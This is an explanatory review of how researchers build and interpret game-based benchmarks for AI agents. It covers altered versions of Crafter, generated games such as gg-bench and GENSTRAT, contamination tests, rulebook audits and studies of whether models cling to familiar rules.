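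Chance makes playability harder to guarantee. In the world with the rewritten recipes, an iron block has a 10% chance of giving a sapling, and the mined block becomes bare path. If a failed attempt also uses up the block, a player with ten iron blocks has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of getting a sapling, and would need 22 blocks for a 90% chance. A map could pass a check based on a single simulated run that got a sapling early, even though many players would fail on it. The standard game doesn't have this problem, because saplings come from grass, which stays grass however often the player searches it.

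*Mars* has a looser requirement for health, food and water, called resource balance. If one event raises a level, another must be able to lower it, and vice versa. When cows attack, for instance, the player must be able to recover health in some other way, perhaps by eating zombies. This ensures that a remedy exists, but not that the player can get it in time.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, tested an agent in the world where cows shoot. The agent usually died early when a large herd happened to appear near the start, and it did well when few cows appeared. The rules were the same each time, so a world with playable rules can still have instances that are nearly hopeless.

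The published rules may also make one achievement impossible. In the world that combines terrain and survival changes, plants are inedible, but eating a plant is one of the 22 achievements. Unless the program counts destroying a plant as eating it, no player can unlock all 22 in that world. A search through the crafting recipes could miss this problem, because the survival rules determine what is edible.

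The designers also asked skilled Crafter players to try all seven worlds. After five episodes of practice, the players earned between 16 and 18 points. Hafner's experts averaged 14.3 in the standard game, though the two groups were different people and *Mars* does not report how many took part. The result is good evidence that people can learn these worlds and play them well. It doesn't show that all 22 achievements are possible, since even the best result leaves about four locked.

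### How strange should the rules be?

*Mars* favours rule changes that have an imaginable explanation. For example, water can lie beside stone, as in a cave, zombies might shoot because of a virus, and beef could make the player thirsty because it is very salty. The aim was to let agents use much of what they already know, so that the test wouldn't become a search through arbitrary symbols.

These explanations help less than they seem to, because the agent is never told about the virus, and common sense wouldn't lead it to expect diamonds from stone, however easy the rule is to explain afterwards. The worlds stay manageable mainly because so much stays the same. Tools have the same ingredients, players still need food and water, and better tools still give access to new materials. The designers also limit how many rules they change at once. They consider terrain changes the easiest for an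 agent to cope with and changes to task dependencies the hardest.

Whether to keep familiar names is a separate decision. In *Mars*, a tool's name reliably indicates its ingredients, but a block's name may be misleading. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that transfer knowledge between *Mars* worlds, describes object names there as unreliable indicators of behaviour. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces familiar names in a test based on the factory-building game Factorio, where agents have to find and repair faults. Items, recipes and fluids are given labels such as "mat-232", which stay consistent within each factory, to make familiar Factorio vocabulary less useful.

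The two approaches test different abilities. If a block called "tree" yields stone, the agent has to notice that its expectation is wrong and give it up, whereas if "mat-17" yields "mat-40", it only has to learn the new rule. Neutral labels alone would leave the underlying rules unchanged. Combined with altered recipes, they remove both the help and the interference that come from familiar names. To find out which of these matters, a designer could run the same altered rules once with familiar names and once with neutral labels.

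### How much should the agent know?

*AI GameStore* (2026), a project that evaluates AI with games made for people, rates games from 0 to 5 by how much the player has to discover. A game rated 0, such as ordinary tic-tac-toe, has only stated or obvious rules. A survival game whose crafting recipes the player must work out without a manual rates a 4. A 5 is for very unfamiliar and possibly counter-intuitive worlds, where the player has to plan experiments to find out how things work. On this scale, the *Mars* worlds with altered recipes would rate a 4 or a 5.

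The instructions for agents in *Mars* describe the game as counter-commonsense and warn that some mechanics differ from those of Minecraft, the commercial game on which Crafter is modelled, but don't specify which ones. An agent therefore has a reason to doubt what it remembers before anything goes wrong. Without the warning, the test would also measure whether the agent notices that the rules have changed. Some agents also received the full rules in their instructions, which helps to separate trouble finding a rule from trouble following it.

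Small hints can reveal more than a designer intends. In *Mars*, the instructions for one component of an agent give the example that cutting down a tree might require a tool. This is true in two of the seven worlds, but in the other five it sends the agent looking for a tool it doesn't need.

A failed action in the game has no effect, so an agent that hits a tree and gets nothing can't tell whether it needs a different tool or the tree is useless. A message such as "you need an iron pickaxe" would reveal the hidden rule on the first attempt.

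Even the standard game may have hidden rules. *SmartPlay* (2023), an earlier set of games for testing language models, included a description of Crafter that left out how much material tables and furnaces require, so models had to discover the amounts by playing. *SmartPlay* lists eight stones for a furnace, whereas the standard settings in *Mars* list four. Testers who use the "unaltered" game as a baseline should therefore check that its rules match the ones that models are likely to have read about.

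### What every playable world has in common

Each safeguard rules out some worlds, and the ones that remain share features that an agent could learn. The recipes provide a clear example. Every pickaxe in *Mars* contains wood, so the player must be able to get the first piece of wood without a pickaxe. Suppose each item has a single source, and the program picks what the player needs for mining it at random from five options: bare hands, a sapling, or a pickaxe of wood, stone or iron. The first piece of wood is then possible in only two cases:

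- its source needs bare hands, with probability 1/5;
- its source needs a sapling, and the source of saplings needs bare hands, with probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25.

In total, 6/25 of random draws avoid a deadlock over wood, so 76% are unplayable for that reason alone. Every tool also requires a table, so the player must be able to gather the table's material without a pickaxe. If the program picks that material at random from wood, stone, coal, iron and diamond, only about 10% of draws meet both conditions.

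All seven published worlds meet them, and in each one the player can collect both the wood and the material for the table by hand. An agent that had learned this from other worlds made by the same program could begin every new world by hitting each kind of block with bare hands, confident of finding what it needed for its first tool. This is a sensible way to explore anyway, but the agent would have an advantage over one that had to think of it.

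Resource balance gives an agent a different kind of clue about the changed rules. *Mars* suggests that an agent that finds lava safe to walk on might guess that water is dangerous. That guess depends on the designers' sense of fairness and would be useless in a world made by someone else. Xiao and colleagues' agent relies on a broader regularity, which is that the kinds of interaction stay the same while objects swap roles. It learns in standard Crafter that some things yield materials when the player uses the right tool, then works out which things those are in an altered world.

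A designer could weaken these patterns by also changing the ingredients of tools, or by accepting worlds in which some achievements are impossible. Agents in those worlds would spend some of their time on goals they cannot reach, and a score of 15 might be the maximum in one world and mediocre in another. Some regularity would still remain, because a player can only make progress in a world that has something useful to collect without tools.

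## Can whole new games be generated instead?

A designer who alters Crafter starts from a game that models have already learned about, and has to work out which of the old advice still holds. Designers can instead produce an unpublished game, for which no advice exists. Ying and colleagues list several ways to do this. Designers can write every game from scratch, which gives them the most control but takes a lot of work. They can change the board, the number of players, the mechanics or the objective of a published game, or combine two published games. They can also have a language model write the games, though Ying and colleagues would still have people play them to check that they make sense and that newcomers can learn them.

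One batch of new games isn't enough, because a game stops being new once AI systems or people have experience of it. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark should be a process that keeps producing games. Four projects show how this could work. All four give the agent the rules, so they test how well it plays an unfamiliar game. Hand-written games with hidden rules, such as ARC-AGI-3, also test whether the agent can discover them.

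### Games written in a short description language

If many games share one engine, a new game needs only a new description. The Video Game Description Language makes this possible for simple arcade games on a grid. A description lists the objects in the game, what happens when two of them touch, and what ends the game. A map made of text characters shows where everything starts. One rule looks like this:

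```
avatar key > killSprite
```

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that translates these lines into English for language models. In its translation of this rule, when the avatar (the player's figure) touches a key, "the key disappears and the avatar obtains it". Changing the object or effect in the line makes a different rule, which the same engine can run and the same program can translate. Other researchers have built generators that write games in this game language.

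Li and colleagues suggest using such generators to keep supplying the test with new games, but their experiments used 118 existing games, many of them modelled on arcade games. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, won about 10% of its attempts across all 118. The researchers then tried nine models on six of the games, giving each model 25 attempts per game. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. It won 96% of its attempts at a navigation game called Escape but none at Boulderdash, where the player has to dig past boulders and fast-moving enemies. A search program won 56% of its attempts at Boulderdash.

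The six games included two sets of levels for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its attempts at levels made by a program and 4% at levels from a well-known human-designed collection. Solutions to the human-designed levels are probably easier to find online, so difficulty seems to have mattered more than memorisation. None of these scores measures how well models would play a newly generated game.

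The description language also limits how new a game can be, because every game consists of objects that move around a grid and touch each other. Ying and colleagues worry that such games are too simple to test how well the strongest models adapt.

### A language model writes the games

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 invent the games for a benchmark called gg-bench. The process has five steps:

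1. The model writes a rulebook for a two-player game that works in plain text.
2. It writes the code that runs the game and a description of the possible moves.
3. Automatic checks remove games that crash, reject their own legal moves or go on for more than 100 moves.
4. A separate agent learns each game by playing against itself for a million steps, and the researchers save four versions of it along the way.
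5. The researchers play the saved versions against each other and keep the game only if one version beats another more than 80% of the time. The loser of that pair becomes the opponent for language models.

In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A player scores the value of each number they claim, but if the number isn't prime, the opponent scores the sum of its factors. Generating 1,000 games cost $1,162, and 126 of them passed all the checks.

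The last step should guarantee that a good player can beat the opponent, but it is easy to pass. Each pair of saved versions plays six matches, and two equally good players who can't draw would finish 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time. Four versions make six pairs, so even a game of pure luck would have roughly a three in four chance of passing.

Seven language models each played 30 matches of every game. The four that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7% and 10% of their matches. Of the three reasoning models, o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

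### A public engine with private cards

In a trading card game, much of the strategy depends on what the individual cards do. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) uses this to divide a new game, TCG-Bench, into a public part and a secret part. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champion cards stay on the table and attack, spells take effect once, and tricks respond to events. The game engine, which contains the code for the turns and card types, is public, and so is a set of practice cards. The official test uses 30 other cards that the researchers keep private and can replace if they leak, without changing the engine.

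New cards can change the best strategy even when the engine stays the same. One of the sample cards, Counterattack, blocks a direct attack and damages the attacker. An attack that may be safe in a set without such cards becomes risky when the opponent might have Counterattack.

The opponent is a program with adjustable strength. For each legal move m, it plays k simulated games to the end with random moves and averages the results:

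score(m) = (1/k) × Σ outcome(sᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where sᵢ is the i-th simulated game. It then chooses the move with the highest score. Alrashed and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 42,000 games and found that the average win rate fell steadily as k rose.

| Simulated games per move (k) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' average win rate | 35.8% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

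xAI's Grok-3 Mini scored highest at the easiest setting, with 53%. The table shows that the difficulty control works, but it does not show how current models would score, because the named models all date from 2025 or earlier.

Alrashed and colleagues also deliberately contaminated SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, by training it on 2,000 records of expert play in the game mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate at k = 5 rose from 16% to 30%.

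The researchers treat this as proof that exposure to a game inflates scores, but the model may partly have learned how to format its answers. In the main tests, a model that failed to put its move between the required markers got a random move instead. When they accepted a legal move anywhere in the answer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from about 20% to about 33% at k = 2, a gain as large as the one from training.

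If the training did teach strategy, keeping some cards private only partly protects the test. It stops a model from memorising those cards' effects, but not from practising the game. Alrashed and colleagues say that practice can raise scores even when it doesn't include the exact games in the test, so a developer could train a model on the public engine and the open cards and expect some of the benefit to carry over.

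### Games assembled from modules

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) builds two-player betting games from modules, pieces of code for actions such as dealing, betting, bidding in an auction or peeking at a card. Each module includes its rules in English, so the program can join these texts into a rulebook. The seed, which determines the map in Crafter, here determines the rules: the deck, the size of the hands, the order of the phases, the conditions that trigger extra rounds, and how hands score.

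In one of the games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, containing the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Players start with 10 chips and put 3 into the pot. Certain combinations of suits give a player a secret position and a look at one of the opponent's cards. Between two rounds of betting, each player may peek at another card, with a 50% risk of paying a chip, and then both draw a card. At the end, players add up the ranks of their cards, adding 3 points for a pair of jacks and subtracting 3 for each king. If ranks count from 10 to 13, a king is worth no more than a 10, so a player who values it as in poker will bet too much.

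The generator tests each set of rules with 2,000 rounds of random play. It rejects a game if players need more than ten moves each on average, if one seat wins more than 65% of the decided rounds, or if too many of the special conditions almost always or almost never apply. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then chose 50 games that differed as much as possible in their kinds of complexity.

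Twelve models played 40,412 matches, nine of the models in April and May 2026 and three in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats. Ratings measure a model's strength in chips per game relative to the average of the twelve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 with +0.64 and two Gemini models with +0.63, but the differences between these four are within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 scored +0.45, and Meta's much older Llama 3.3 came last with −2.56.

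Ratings like these only compare models with each other, but the researchers could calculate perfect play for 27 of the 50 games. Against a perfect player, the top five of the ten models tested broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move as good as perfect play in 99% of the decisions the researchers could score. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close to perfect the models are in those games.

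### What an unclear rulebook does to a score

A model can fill a gap in the instructions for chess from memory, but in a new game it may have only the rulebook. Nine of the GENSTRAT rulebooks, for example, included a forced discard without specifying which card the player loses. The program removes the card the player received first. Suppose the highest total wins, a king counts 13 and a jack 11, and a player receives a king, a jack and a 10 in that order. A player who expects to drop the 10 will bet on a hand worth 24, but the program removes the king and leaves 21. The lost chips then look like the result of poor strategy, although the player made a reasonable guess about the rule.

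Unclear rules also let stored knowledge affect the results. A model is likely to fill the gap with the usual rule from a familiar game, which helps if the program follows the same convention and hurts if it doesn't.

How much this affects a score depends on the opponent. In gg-bench, the trained agent learned from the code and never read the rulebook, so a misleading sentence puts only the language model at a disadvantage. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in all ten, but a sample that small could come out clean even if a fifth of the games had faults. In GENSTRAT, both players read the same rulebook and each plays both seats. That makes the test fairer, although one model may still be better than another at guessing a missing rule.

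Shadarevian and colleagues audited their games much more thoroughly. They and eight language-model reviewers first compared all 50 rulebooks with the program, and found gaps in the rulebooks but no faults in the program. Later they had a language model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone and compared the result with the original. If the two differ, the rulebook, the program or the rebuilt version is wrong.

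To check whether this method catches real faults, the researchers planted changes in the code of ten games and tested each game with both its original and corrected rulebooks.

| Planted change | Effect on play | Versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a legal action | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Charge a cost one step late | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Update the opponent's visible chips late | Yes | 20 of 20 |
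| Discard the newest card instead of the oldest | Yes | 6 of 8 |
| Reword the text | No | None |
| Split a simultaneous step in two | No | None |

The method caught 66 of the 68 harmful changes and raised no false alarms over the harmless ones. It was less precise on the 50 games as models had played them, where it raised 82 flags. When the researchers replayed each case, most turned out to be mistakes in the rebuilt games. Two were new problems with the wording of the rules, including a discard pile described as face-up although only the player who discarded a card could see it. Across all their checks, the researchers found one fault in the program, which had affected about 1% of matches, and revised 34 of the 50 rulebooks.

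They then reran 542 matches from those 34 games with the same deals and the corrected rules. Models made the same decision as before 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% when the prompt is identical, so the corrections changed few decisions. One of the seven rerun pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, gave a significantly different result, but the companies may have updated the models in the meantime. Unclear wording therefore seems to have had little effect on the GENSTRAT ranking. This may not hold for gg-bench, where only one side depends on the rulebook.

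### How new are the new games?

Generating a new game makes memorised moves useless and many memorised strategies unreliable, but most of the mechanics still appear in models' training data. GENSTRAT games, for example, are made of bets, bluffs and auctions, so a model can apply familiar advice, such as often folding a weak hand, without having seen a solution to the game.

Some generated games may already have been published in another form. In Isolation, one of the gg-bench games, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player who leaves the other without a legal move wins. The first player can always win by taking square 7, the middle square, and then mirroring the opponent's moves. If the opponent takes 3, the first player takes 11. Mathematicians have studied this game for decades as a form of Dawson's chess,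 so a model could know the theory behind it without having seen gg-bench.

Verma and colleagues measured the originality of the generated games with a program that detects plagiarism in code. The typical game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match among the other generated games, compared with 0.72 for a collection of plagiarised programs. This is evidence that the games differ from each other, but it doesn't show whether any of them matches a game in a mathematics book.

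The deeper problem is that the model writing the games was trained on much the same text as the models playing them. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o writing the games, only ten of 1,000 passed the checks, and eight of those were nearly identical versions of tic-tac-toe. The checks probably make the games look less varied than they were when written, because simple games are easier to code correctly and so more likely to pass. Number games made up 20% of o1's games before the checks and 37% afterwards, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. Alrashed and colleagues also warn that tests written by language models may be too similar and reflect the biases of the model that wrote them.

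GENSTRAT does not have a language model invent each game, but its modules still come from known card games. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore tested whether familiarity with poker explained their results. They measured how similar each game was to Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions used in research. If the leading models were winning by recognising poker, their advantage should have been greatest in the most similar games. Their advantage was instead larger in the less similar games, though similarity made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for complexity.

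This is good evidence that the leading models don't win just because they know more poker than the others. It reveals little about how much knowing poker helps all of them, because a rating measures the difference between players and isn't affected by knowledge they share.

One three-card game shows how a model can combine old knowledge with new reasoning. A player with a king or a jack can bet against an opponent who is known to hold the queen. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out that the player should always bet with the king and bluff with the jack 9 times out of 13. Betting on the best card and sometimes bluffing with the worst is standard advice in Kuhn poker, but the right bluffing frequency depends on the stakes, so the models had to calculate it for this game.

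The ranking also held up outside betting, so the betting games measure something broader than skill at poker. Ten models played six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and their combined results had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the original ratings. The correlation with LMArena, a general leaderboard for chatbots, was lower, at 0.72.

Testers can also check how familiar a game is to models before anyone plays it. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generates long text adventures by having a language model add new places, creatures, recipes, actions and quests to a hand-written game. Before play, models take a multiple-choice quiz about the new world, and any game whose quiz they do too well on is discarded. In one game that was kept, GPT-5 answered 37% of the questions correctly before playing and 71% after 500 steps. It completed only 3 of the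 24 stages of the main quest, while a human player completed 9.

The games use ordinary names such as "goblin" and "wooden log", which reveal more to a model than neutral labels like "mat-232" in the Factorio test. The quiz partly compensates, because it detects answers that a model can guess from a name as well as those it remembers. But it mainly covers facts, such as recipes and where to find things. A model could get all of these wrong and still know from other adventure games to collect materials, make better weapons and avoid strong enemies early on.

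Another drawback of new games, compared with altered ones, is that they have no standard version. Testers can't compare an agent's scores before and after a rule change to tell how much its memory was helping. They also can't test whether the agent would keep following a familiar rule that no longer holds, because a new game has no earlier rules for it to remember.

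## Do agents carry the standard rules into an altered game?

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave language models eleven familiar tasks with one assumption changed in each. The tasks included arithmetic in unusual number bases and chess with the knights and bishops starting on each other's squares. The chess pieces moved as usual, but some standard openings became illegal. A knight on b1 can normally open by moving to c3, for example, but a bishop on b1 can't move until a pawn gets out of its way. The researchers told the models about each change and asked separate questions to check that they had understood it. The models often did better than chance under the new conditions, but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

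Reinforcement learning agents can have the same weakness even when they aren't trained on text. HackAtari, a toolkit that Quentin Delfosse and colleagues released in 2024, changes how Atari games behave. In a 2025 follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, they tested trained agents on simplified versions of games the agents had learned. The agents' scores fell sharply, while human players coped. Added difficulty can't explain the drop because the games had become easier, so the agents must have relied on something that the changes removed. In Pong, for instance, an agent can learn to position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works only while the opponent plays as usual.

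The chess test supplied the new rule, and the Atari agents had no chance to learn one. In *Mars*, a language model has to discover the new rules during play.

### GPT-4 in altered survival games

The *Mars* experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-4, so the scores are dated. The model received a text description of the squares around the player and of the player's health and supplies, then chose an action. The simplest agent, ReAct, had GPT-4 write out its reasoning as it played. The researchers ran it nine times in standard Crafter and nine times in each of the seven altered worlds. To check that GPT-4 knew the standard game, they also asked it 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter. It answered 81% correctly, although common sense would be enough for some of the questions.

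The reward is roughly the number of achievements unlocked, out of 22. ReAct averaged 7.7 in the standard game, 7.4 when only the terrain changed and 6.4 when only the survival rules changed. It averaged 5.0 when only the task dependencies changed (what each block yields, which tool it needs and what materials are needed to make things). The average fell to 1.5 when both survival rules and task dependencies changed, and to 0.7 when all three kinds of rule changed. These drops occurred even though the instructions warned the agent that the game defied common sense.

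Two more elaborate agents had five episodes to learn. One of them kept a "skill library" of plans that had worked. It earned 8.0 in the standard game but only 1.5 in the world with new task dependencies, far less than ReAct. Mistaken plans in the library may explain the low score. Wood comes from grass in that world, but one saved plan was "mine the tree block to get wood". The researchers infer that the agent set out to chop a tree, pulled up grass by accident, received wood and saved its original plan, so the library stored the standard rule as if experience had confirmed it.

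The other agent wrote down general rules after each step of its plan. It earned 5.6 when task dependencies changed, more than the skill library, but only 0.1 when everything changed.

ReAct could also see only about the last ten steps of play. If it discovered that stone gives diamonds and then spent twenty steps running from zombies, it could no longer see that discovery. Some of its failures may therefore have come from forgetting the new rules rather than from applying the old ones.

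### Was the altered game simply harder?

As with disguised games, a player with no memory of the original can show how much of a drop comes from difficulty. Here that player is DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that learns to predict the results of its actions. It started from nothing in each world and trained for a million steps. Subtracting its loss from ReAct's gives a rough estimate of how much memory hurt ReAct:

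extra loss = (ReAct, standard − ReAct, altered) − (DreamerV3, standard − DreamerV3, altered)

This gives (7.7 − 1.5) − (11.5 − 9.6) = 4.3 for the world with new survival rules and task dependencies, and (7.7 − 0.7) − (11.5 − 5.1) = 0.6 for the world where all three kinds of rule change. The table shows the average rewards and the result for every world. Its last column comes from a separate test in which DreamerV3 trained only in standard Crafter and then played the altered worlds.

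| Rules changed | ReAct | DreamerV3, trained in each world | ReAct's extra loss | DreamerV3, trained only in Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 11.5 | | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.3 | −1.9 | 5.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Task dependencies | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 7.1 | −3.4 | 3.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | 4.8 | 6.6 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| Survival and tasks | 1.5 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
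| All three | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

ReAct's collapse in the world with the figure of 4.3 seems to have had little to do with difficulty, since DreamerV3 learned to play that world almost as well as the standard game. The world with all three changes, at 0.6, seems to have been hard for any player. In the other five worlds, ReAct lost no more than DreamerV3 did, and the average over all seven is −0.6. On this measure, one world shows strong signs of harmful memory and the rest show little or none.

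The measure is weak. Rewards varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3.4 for DreamerV3 in the world where the estimate is 4.3. If the runs are independent, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.1, so chance variation between test runs probably doesn't explain it, but the estimate of 0.6 is indistinguishable from zero. Retraining DreamerV3 could shift its scores further.

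A million steps of training is also at least a hundred times as long as an episode, which lasts at most 10,000 steps. DreamerV3's reward shows how well a program can eventually master a world, but not how hard it is to work out the rules in a single episode, as ReAct had to.

Subtraction also gives a lost point the same weight for both agents, although DreamerV3 earned far more points in the standard game. ReAct lost a larger share of its standard reward than DreamerV3 did in both altered worlds. It kept 19% when survival rules and task dependencies changed and 9% when everything changed, while DreamerV3 kept 83% and 44% respectively.

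The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of reference player. PPO, a simpler learning program than DreamerV3, was also trained from scratch in each world. Its reward fell from 1.9 in the standard game to −0.6 in the world with new survival rules and task dependencies, and to 0.1 in the world with all three changes. Replacing DreamerV3 with PPO gives an extra loss of 3.7 in the first altered world and 5.2 in the second, which reverses their order. PPO is a poor reference, though, because it barely learned to play at all.

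The last column of the table compares two versions of the same agent, DreamerV3, in a world with new survival rules and task dependencies. The version trained only in Crafter earned 2.2, and the version trained in the new world earned 9.6. The Crafter training clearly transferred badly, but the 7.4-point gap combines two effects, because the Crafter-trained version had learned some wrong rules and had no chance to learn the right ones.

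### Giving the agent the old rules

To show that old knowledge does harm, researchers need to vary that knowledge and keep everything else the same. *Mars* reports a test of this kind in an appendix, which added a description of standard Crafter's rules to ReAct's instructions and reran the agent in all eight worlds.

In worlds with the standard task dependencies, the description raised the reward slightly, by between 0.1 and 0.6. In all four worlds with new task dependencies, it lowered the reward. The largest drop, from 5.0 to 1.8, was in the world where only the task dependencies had changed. In the other three, the drop was between 0.4 and 0.7, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

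This test is better evidence of harm than the subtraction, because the model, the worlds and their difficulty all stay the same. However, it only covers written rules, and GPT-4 may have treated the description as information about the current game and so relied on it more than it would have relied on a memory. The test shows that the standard recipes can mislead an agent badly, but not how far GPT-4 was already following them without the reminder.

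### Finding a rule, believing it and planning with it

Suppose a table costs two diamonds, as it does in one of the altered worlds. An agent can go wrong in three ways:

- It never picks up a diamond, so it never finds out what a table costs.
- It sees the table use up two diamonds but still believes that tables are made of wood.
- It notes that a table costs two diamonds, then plans to collect wood for one.

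The *Mars* logs include examples of agents failing to discover a rule, to believe it and to plan with it. In one world, mining a diamond by hand yields coal. The rule-writing agent usually didn't try this, because diamonds require an iron pickaxe in the standard game. When it once mined a diamond by accident and received coal, it wrote down that interacting with a diamond block "collects the diamond". In another case, the agent correctly noted that it needed diamonds for a table, then produced a new plan that began with gathering wood. A handful of logs is not enough to tell how common these mistakes are.

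When the researchers gave ReAct the true rules of the world with new survival rules and task dependencies, its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. In the standard game, giving it the true rules raised its reward only from 7.7 to 7.9. The gap between the two games therefore shrank from 6.2 points to 3.0, which suggests that about half of the original gap arose because the agent didn't know the new rules.

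The other half could come from disbelief, poor planning, or the world being harder even for a player who knows its rules. If DreamerV3's loss of 1.9 points is a fair measure of that difficulty, disbelief and poor planning together account for only about one point. But they did play some part. In the logs, one agent kept searching for a tree to get wood, although it was near stone that it could have mined by hand.

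Zhou and colleagues later tried to keep the language model from disbelieving the rules by storing them outside it. Before each action, the model predicted whether the action would succeed. The system compared these predictions with what happened in the game, extracted rules from the differences and turned them into code. When the code's prediction for a planned action differed from the model's, the system used the code's prediction and sent the model an explanation so that it could choose again.

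By the end of learning, the code corrected 92% of a set of predictions that the model had got wrong, and the average reward over all eight worlds had risen from 3.6 to 6.7. The agent earned 6.4 when only the task dependencies changed, but still only 3.2 when the survival rules changed too, and 1.3 with all three changes. The 92% is an overall figure, and the code may have done worse in those last two worlds. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their rules were too simple to capture several changes at once, which would be a failure to discover the full rules. Even with accurate predictions, though, an agent has to put together a long plan, and checking each action doesn't produce one.

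Their agent also earned more in the world where cows shoot and zombies are edible (13.8) than in the standard game (9.5). Only the survival rules differ between the two. An altered game can evidently be easier than the original for some agents, so an agent's score could hold steady or rise even while old knowledge harms its play.

### Choosing between a familiar law and an altered one

Physics allows a cleaner test of belief, because researchers can write both the old rule and the new one as formulas. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated experiments around 20 famous laws and alters each law. For example, the time a pendulum takes to swing normally depends on its length and not its mass, but in the altered version it depends on both. The agent's instructions include a warning that the simulated world may differ from familiar laws.

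In the part of the test called identification, the agent receives both laws in a single formula:

G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x)

Here x stands for the settings of the experiment, g for the familiar law and g′ for the altered one. The hidden number s is 0 if the familiar law holds and 1 if the altered one does. The agent is given both laws and must choose between them by comparing them with its observations. In the discovery part, it receives no formulas and must work out the law from data.

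Nine models took the test, with three attempts at each law. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a model's predictions for new settings were all within the permitted error. Each entry gives the result for familiar laws, then for altered ones.

| Model | Identification, four observations | Discovery, four observations | Discovery, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 / 100 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 95 |
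| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 / 100 | 100 / 18 | 100 / 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 18 | 98 / 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 / 95 | 100 / 15 | 75 / 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 / 45 | 92 / 15 | 75 / 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97 / 58 | 87 / 17 | 48 / 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 87 / 40 | 78 / 10 | 37 / 3 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 83 / 38 | 73 / 10 | 57 / 8 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 42 / 2 | 22 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The identification column comes closest to isolating the effect of an agent's prior beliefs. Whichever law is true, the agent does much the same calculation: it works out what both laws predict and checks which prediction fits. The observations contain no random error. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 95% of attempts when the familiar law was true and only 45% when the altered one was. Always choosing the familiar law would score 100% and 0%, while always following the data would score 100% on both. Luna's results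 look like a mixture of the two.

The four strongest models showed almost no bias toward the familiar laws. When given observations, GPT-6 Astra chose well every time under either law. Without any, it got 98% of the familiar laws right and none of the altered ones, which is reasonable when there is no evidence of a change. Four observations were enough to make it switch to the altered law.

Discovery was much harder, and with four observations every model did far worse on the altered laws. Most of this drop need not come from models disbelieving that the law had changed, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws are a burden when it has. A model that recognises the pendulum can recall the usual formula and check it against the observations. It has to find the formula for an altered law, and some altered laws have extra terms that four observations may not determine. When GPT-6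 Astra could choose its own experiments and run as many as it liked, its success on altered laws rose from 20% to 95%. The weaker models gained little from this freedom or did worse.

A second set of 24 experiments helps to separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. Its laws come from papers published between the end of April and the middle of September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised even the unaltered versions. If memory alone explained the lower success on altered laws, altering these ones should make no difference. With four observations, the nine models together succeeded in 52% of attempts at the unaltered laws and 26% of attempts at the altered ones, compared with 84% and 14% for the famous laws.

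Altered laws thus seem harder even when a model has memorised neither version, but the gap in scores is much larger for famous laws. Memory probably explains some of that larger gap, since it raises scores on the familiar versions and may also lower them on the altered ones. We can't tell how much it explains, because the researchers altered the two sets of laws in different ways, and general knowledge of physics could help a model guess an unaltered law it has never seen.

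Zhao and colleagues also recorded how often models found the exact formula. For altered famous laws, GPT-6 Astra found it in only 1.7% of attempts when running its own experiments, although its predictions were accurate in 95% of attempts. They observe that strong models tend to fit the data with polynomials, flexible formulas that can follow a curve closely without being the law behind it. An agent could use such a formula to predict what happens in a game, at least under conditions like those it has tested, without having discovered the rule.

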